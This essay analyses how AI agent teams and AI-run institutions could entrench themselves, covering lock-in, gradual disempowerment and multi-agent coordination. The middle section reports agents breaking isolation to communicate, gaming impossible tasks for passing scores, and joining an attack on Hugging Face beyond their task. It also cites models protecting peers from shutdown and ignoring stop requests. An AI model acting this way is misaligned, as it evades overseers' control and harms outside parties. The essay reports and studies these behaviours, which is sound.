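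None of these tests measured persistence. An agent that ignores a request to stop has entrenched itself only if its operator has no other way to stop it, and in every test the researchers could end the run.

### Teams with and without a coordinator

Researchers have begun to compare ways of organizing teams of AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. When agents worked independently and their answers were merely collected, errors rose to about 17 times the level for a single agent. When a central coordinator checked the work, errors rose to about four times that level. Teams whose members discussed the work fell in between.

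The best structure for performance depends on the kind of work, as it does for companies in a recession. A coordinator improved results by about 81% on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, but teams without one did better at searching the web. On tasks where each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than a single agent.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Huang and colleagues made one agent in each team introduce errors into tasks such as programming and translation. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the two structures without such a hierarchy. Presumably the supervisor and the other worker each had a chance to catch the errors.

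The experiments gave each team a fixed task and measured the quality of its work. They did not test how long a team would last or what would happen if it lost its coordinator for good, so they are not evidence that central control makes AI teams last. A fault-tolerant team can finish its job even if a member fails, but that does not necessarily make it self-perpetuating. It could complete a translation despite a bad member and then disband. An organization can also survive without doing its job, as Gray's zombie organizations do.

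### The agents that were meant to be alone

A case from July 2026 comes closer to testing that, because the agents were not supposed to form a team. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

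The agent that founded the main message board had the same task as a newcomer with a much larger computing budget, so it sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the successor a "new boss" and the result a sprawling hierarchy. The structure seems looser in METR's figures, where the successor sent about a fifth of all assignments at first but only about a twentieth two days later, when other coordinators were running the attack. Nobody had appointed any of the coordinators, and they had no formal power to punish agents that ignored them.

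The agents also developed rules about ownership, holds and vetoes. One agent wanted to replace a shared file whose owner had stopped responding. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, which gave the others no real chance to veto it.

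Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others, so individual self-preservation was not what held the group together. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a related pattern in which models protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. If an agent will sacrifice itself for a group or a shared goal, testing whether it resists its own shutdown could miss the group or goal, which is more durable than the agent.

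Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of an outside process. All eleven coordinators that METR identified as most important to the attack were gone by then or soon afterwards. Activity dropped sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. So many ordinary agents stopped at once that the effect of losing them can't be separated from the effect of losing the coordinators. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring. The case therefore gives no usable estimate of *q*, and there was no similar group under a single commander to compare it with.

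It gives more evidence about how such groups re-form. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6. Within about two days of the restart, agents had set up two new ones, and the founder of the larger didn't know about the other. A later set of agents rediscovered that board and adopted a convention the first group had invented for proving who had written a message. Similar agents in similar conditions rebuilt the organization without a central authority to keep it going, and its written records let newcomers start where others had stopped.

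METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover. The outline of events is reliable, but the more detailed percentages are estimates.

The case also makes it less clear that spreading decisions among many agents provides a check. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, although they recognized in their written reasoning that it went beyond their task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that nearly all the activity came from one unreleased model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent could have refused, but a veto stops a bad plan only if some member disagrees with it, and copies of the same model will often agree.

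## Institutions run by AI

OpenAI's agents kept their unplanned organization going for a few days. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution staffed by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of ending in any given year would have to be about 0.00007%. For modern monarchies, which are among the most durable dictatorships, that chance is about 2%, nearly 30,000 times as high.

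The paper claims that such an institution is feasible but says little about whether anyone will build one. It defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of society. Human extinction and a permanent world constitution would both be examples. The institution's goals could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons or honouring a particular religion.

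### How AI could keep goals fixed

The institution would first need a detailed record of its goals. A written text leaves gaps; the Bible, for example, doesn't discuss technologies its writers never imagined, and nobody can ask them now. An AGI could question the founders about many different hard cases while they were alive, then answer new questions as they would have. If someone learns to copy a human brain into software, copies of the founders could answer those questions themselves.

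Hardware occasionally corrupts a digit of stored data. An institution run by AI can correct these errors by keeping several copies and restoring the version that most of them share. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong at each check, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. For long calculations, the institution could run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

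If copies are kept on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilization. At that rate, an institution's median lifespan would be about 700,000 years. They expect an institution run by AI to do better, because it can't catch a disease and doesn't need crops. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with enough dust to kill plants.

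Error correction keeps a program running exactly as written, but a program that learns may still change its goals. For important decisions, the institution could therefore restart the original AI, brief it on the situation and ask for its judgement. To guard against a slanted briefing, the institution could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares consulting the original AI to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

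Most of the institution's AI systems would do ordinary work, and the institution could often reset them to a state it had already tested. Research takes longer and requires more learning, so the AI systems doing it would work under supervisors that knew less about the subject and had less chance to drift. Loyal AI systems would also replace soldiers, officials and engineers, so no group of people could bring the institution down by refusing to work.

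A designer would still have to choose whether each supervisor interprets the goals for itself or all of them defer to one central interpreter. Finnveden and colleagues lean towards the central interpreter when the goals are complex, because it could spend far more effort on each ruling and everyone would follow the same one. Separate interpretations might diverge until parts of the institution came into conflict. But relying on a single interpreter would make the whole institution depend on it, so they suggest using several, which would settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling.

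### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on AGI, but the AGI need not be more intelligent than a capable human. It also depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. To achieve the longest lifespans, an institution would also need uncontested military and economic dominance.

Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than today's companies do. It could forbid competing AI, which would let it use slow, expensive methods. It could also accept an AI whose values only roughly matched its own, since many generations of humans wouldn't preserve those values perfectly either. If nobody solves alignment, they expect the world to end up ruled by misaligned AI systems rather than return to ordinary politics.

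They call the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident about lifespans of millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could last that long by stagnating completely. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

It would be very hard to confirm any of this by experience. If a hundred such institutions each ran for a hundred years without a failure, that would show only that their failure rate was probably below 0.03% a year. That limit is more than 400 times the rate needed for an even chance of lasting a million years. Confidence would have to come from understanding how the AI systems work, which researchers can't yet do well.

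### Four reasons governments have not lasted

Finnveden and colleagues list four past sources of instability and argue that each could matter less in the future. These sources fit the earlier formula, *h = a + d × q*, if *h* is the yearly chance that an institution stops pursuing its original goals.

| Source of instability | Term | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | *a* | Not unless one power or alliance dominated the world |
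| Ageing and death | *d*, and *q* if a death leads to a struggle over the succession | Yes for AI officials, but a human ruler would also need life extension |
| New technology and values | *a* | Only later, because AI would first speed up change |
| Internal rebellion | *d* for coups against a leader, *a* for revolutions | Mostly, if the AI stayed loyal and nobody else took control of it |

Foreign enemies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec Empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI doesn't remove the danger from outsiders, since foreign powers would have AI too. A world government would remove it. Finnveden and colleagues note that such a government has been technically possible for only a short time,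 so its absence so far is weak evidence about whether one will form.

Ageing may do less to limit dictators' rule than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age. Other people remove most dictators before old age does. If rivals remove a dictator at a rate of 8% a year and old age does so at 3%, he rules for about 9 years on average, and would rule for about 12.5 without ageing.

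However, an average can hide the most dangerous cases. In the same example, the share of dictators who last fifty years rises fivefold, from about 0.3% to 1.5%. Ageing may also matter more now. According to Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

The economist Bryan Caplan puts much more weight on leaders' deaths. According to Finnveden and colleagues, he argues in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. After Mao died, for example, Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that "succession is the key to longevity" for a totalitarian state. He thinks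 contact with freer and richer countries demoralizes potential successors.

Sandberg and Caplan can both be right, because Sandberg estimated how long a ruler stays in office and Caplan asked what happens to the ruler's ideology afterwards. For example, the Chinese Communist Party survived Mao's death, but many of his policies didn't. So *q* can be high for a totalitarian state's goals even when the regime itself is safe.

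An AI official doesn't age, and an identical copy can replace it, which brings *q* close to zero. MacAskill imagines Stalin having his mind copied in the 1950s, so that every member of the Politburo, the army and the police was a copy of him. If the copies didn't fight over which of them should rule, Stalin would have had no succession to worry about and no colleagues with different ideas.

New technology has changed values in the past. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such changes would end once people or AI had invented every major technology. The changes might end sooner if one coalition became so strong that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it. But AI would first have to bring the world to that point, and MacAskill and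 Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. So this part of *a* would probably rise sharply before it fell.

A rebellion can come from a regime's own supporters, such as its generals, or from a population that overwhelms the regime even though its supporters stay loyal. AI soldiers and officials that never wavered would rule out the first kind. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho extends this point to whole elites, arguing that wealth and military power have always depended on a country's people, and that if AI ends that dependence, elites will have less reason to keep the institutions that give those people a say.

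To prevent the second kind, the institution might have to watch everyone. Computing power that Finnveden and colleagues considered comparable to a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of the world's 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the size of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would be below $20 trillion after two decades. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that everyone would need a watcher, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space.

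Replacing loyal generals with loyal machines creates a new danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that automated armies could make coups easier, because someone could plant hidden instructions in them or seize control through a cyberattack. A successful hacker would also capture the enemy's weapons intact instead of destroying them, as a bomb would. Automation might therefore make attempts to take power much rarer, but make a successful one far more complete.

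### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who are very likely to hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks people today may already be able to start such a process.

Doubling the term at each stage does not make power permanent if the risk of losing it stays the same per stage. If that risk is 10%, the chance of getting through ten stages, which would take just over 10,000 years, is about 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further stages. If the risk halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 81%. The leaders' yearly risk of losing power then falls by three-quarters each time the term doubles, compared with half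 when the risk per stage is constant.

History has few examples of institutions whose risk of ending keeps falling. Scheffer and colleagues found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries after it formed, though gaps in the records may explain some of the rise. MacAskill would reply that those states lacked the technology that makes each stage safer.

He thinks the technology would also give rulers a motive to hold on to power, because rapid change would frighten them into protecting themselves and longer lives would give them more years to enjoy their power. Concentrating global power would remove competition between countries and ideologies, which has been a major cause of change. At the extreme, one person would rule the world. That person might give up power or reconsider his values, but he would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

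Finnveden and colleagues also argue that even a small yearly chance of permanent lock-in adds up over time. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years and about a 95% chance within three thousand. This argument holds only if such states are permanent, which is the point in dispute. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of one kind of lock-in, stable totalitarianism, below 1%. MacAskill's claim that lasting effects are fairly likely covers many milder outcomes, so it doesn't conflict with that estimate.

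### Whether a world government would decay

The economist Robin Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* whether a single global system would decline with age. Large software programs usually do. New features tend to make parts of a program depend on one another in unplanned ways, which makes later changes harder, until the owners discard it and write a new one. Legal systems also grow more tangled, although a ruler can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. By contrast, industries with many different firms seem to keep growing and innovating even though the individual firms decline.

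Hanson leaves the question open and wonders whether a simple government made of separate parts would be safe. Finnveden and colleagues would presumably answer that an AI institution can undo unwanted changes by resetting itself. Resetting would restore its goals and original judges, but not its power grid, factories and regulations, which have to change as conditions do. Even with its judges perfectly preserved, the institution could end up with systems that no human or AI could safely modify.

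But an institution can decline without dying. Hanson himself notes that older firms grow more slowly but that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age. A slow firm can lose its customers to a better one, but a world government would have no rivals, so it might stay in power for a very long time while working badly, as Gray's zombie organizations do. Decay is therefore a better objection to the claim that the institution would remain competent than to the claim that it would last.

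Hanson points out that a government without external competition is freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he had missed the most worrying possibility, a world government that is competent but has bad values. Such a government could arise through futarchy, his proposal to choose the policies that betting markets predict will best achieve a stated goal. A government that used futarchy well might avoid decay and pursue a badly chosen goal indefinitely.

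### Shared mistakes and changing values

Majority voting works well only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose seven copies of an AI vote and each has a 10% chance of judging wrongly. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If the copies all have the same flaw and see the same evidence, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no matter how many copies vote.

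Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction depends on errors being independent, which they think is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger disruptions. Copies of a model also share any flaw from its training. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face came almost entirely from copies of one model, and few of the copies already active on the message board held back.

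Giving the copies different experiences would reveal judgements that depend on what each learned first, but it might miss a flaw they all share. Independently designed AI systems would be better at catching one another's mistakes, but they would also be more likely to interpret the goals differently, which the central interpreter is meant to prevent. So the institution would have to accept some risk of a shared mistake or some risk of a split. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about outside threats is cybersecurity, because centralized power might allow a hack to cause worldwide damage that it couldn't cause in a more divided world.

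Copying an AI doesn't guarantee stable values either. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson points out that firms, clubs and cities have no fixed lifespan, yet their values change a great deal. Human values seem to consist of many overlapping habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's values are made up in a similar way, new experiences could alter them.

If an institution's goal is to preserve democracy and people later learn to copy their own minds, someone must decide whether each copy gets a vote. The founders never considered this, so the restarted judge has to learn a lot about the new world before it can answer, and what it learns might change its values. If several judges learn the same facts in different orders and then disagree, the disagreement reveals a problem but doesn't show what the founders would have wanted.

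Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider dangerous questions. It could ban certain arguments, halt progress in philosophy or, at the extreme, halt technological change. This would probably work for a dominant institution on Earth, but it would leave the institution unable to respond to anything new. Carvalho's essay opens with Edmund Burke's warning that a state must be able to change in order to preserve itself. Burke was writing about states with enemies and restless subjects, and an institution that had neither could be much more rigid and still survive.

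Resetting also works only if the AI systems allow it. Current agents usually, but not always, obey a stop request when they can confirm who sent it. Even a low refusal rate would matter over a million years.

### Rivals outside the institution

The argument for the longest lifespans assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to create and arm the institution. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of MacAskill's book on the long-term future, calls this a utopian hope because it would require something close to world peace while climate change strained governments. He adds that China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an era of competing philosophies that MacAskill admires, coincided with the Warring States period, when there was no empire to impose a single doctrine. Schliesser doesn't think, however, that diverse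 values always require war.

This is a good objection to treating such an institution as likely. It is a weaker objection to the claim that one is feasible, because that claim only describes what would happen if the powers agreed. Dominance might also come without agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two economies that follow the same accelerating curve, *e^(t²)*, one period apart. The leader is about 20 times as large after one period and about 150 times as large after two. A single AGI project might gain dominance in the same way, although so far no developer has kept a clear lead for long.

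Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks that of all the sources of change, technology is least likely to remove rivalry. He argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that better technology could end ageing, natural disasters and most disorder within a society, while leaving societies just as able to attack one another. He describes his own case for lock-in as underdeveloped. If rivals remain, an institution can't both minimize drift and defend itself, because if it freezes its technology to protect its values, it will fall behind those that don't.

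### Lock-in without a centre

A world of many powers could also become permanent if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, because each power could keep what it had. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where whoever first settled a star system might be able to hold it forever. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. He suggests a defensive advantage could last if defence were still easier once there were no new weapons left to invent.

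Treaties could also fix a divided world in place. Two countries might build armies of AI systems that put a treaty ahead of orders from either government. Each side would inspect the other's AI to confirm this, and neither could later order an attack that the treaty forbade. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe "treaty bots", independent AI systems that would enforce an agreement from outside. Both arrangements depend on reading an AI's goals reliably enough that a hostile government couldn't hide an exception in them.

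The same technology might let rulers share power within a country. In Magaloni's model of dictatorship, a ruler can't credibly promise to reward loyal colleagues later, because he could break the promise. The promise would be credible if the army would refuse an order to break it. AI could therefore make shared rule at least as durable as personal rule. MacAskill gives the American founders as a possible example. Their constitution divided power and has preserved some of their values for more than two centuries, and AI-enforced institutions might preserve those values for much longer.

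Competition can also narrow the range of possible futures even when nobody is in charge. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which the most ambitious and aggressive beings outgrow all others, so an observer could predict roughly what it would contain without knowing who would win any particular war. Hanson accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but expects this to happen much faster if central bodies regulate it. Separation can also be permanent, because no later government can reunite groups that leave Earth in many directions and travel too far apart to coordinate.

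MacAskill has argued that society may need to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues likewise suggest an institution that resists all change except through processes it has endorsed, such as voting. Hanson objects that any body strong enough to protect open debate worldwide could also end it. AI-enforced limits on that body might help, but only if its founders got them right before it became powerful.

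### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no one set out to take it. People influence the economy and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because these systems need them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

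AI could weaken institutions' reasons to serve people, one job at a time. A company that insists on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that lets AI decide. Workers would earn less, so businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. The government would come to depend on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to voters. Those companies could then spend some of their profits to win political support for further automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be practically irreversible even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

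The argument depends on competition forcing people to delegate to AI and on people failing to act while they still have votes. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would act in time, because economic pressure also affects the politics and culture through which they would have to resist. That may be too pessimistic, since voters can tax AI companies without earning wages, and many would notice their incomes falling. But a country that slowed automation on its own might lose ground to others, so an effective limit would probably need international agreement. A central authority could enforce such a limit more easily, which is a reason to have one, but it might also lock in other policies.

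In the formula, replacing people with AI lowers *a* for the economic and political system, because the system can no longer collapse when people stop cooperating. This doesn't require any leader to become more secure or any particular ideology to survive. People's lack of influence lasts even if the companies and governments involved keep changing.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives have publicly disagreed about handing decision-making power to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity would eventually hand this power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman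 of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The Straits Times noted that his post did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

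Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) lists his examples of tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He said giving AI more freedom in such work is often clearly desirable and would save many lives.

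The distinction is easy to apply to a car but harder to apply to a government department. An AI that drafts the rules, assesses the claims and hears the appeals is completing tasks, but it is also doing most of the governing. The lock-in and gradual disempowerment arguments both suggest a different test, whether people could still take the work back. An elected minister still governs if they can dismiss the AI and run the department without it, but they have much less control, whatever their legal powers, if dismissing it would mean closing the department.

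Software may be the hardest case, because it includes the code that builds the next AI. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September and was speeding up work on its successor. Amodei said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.
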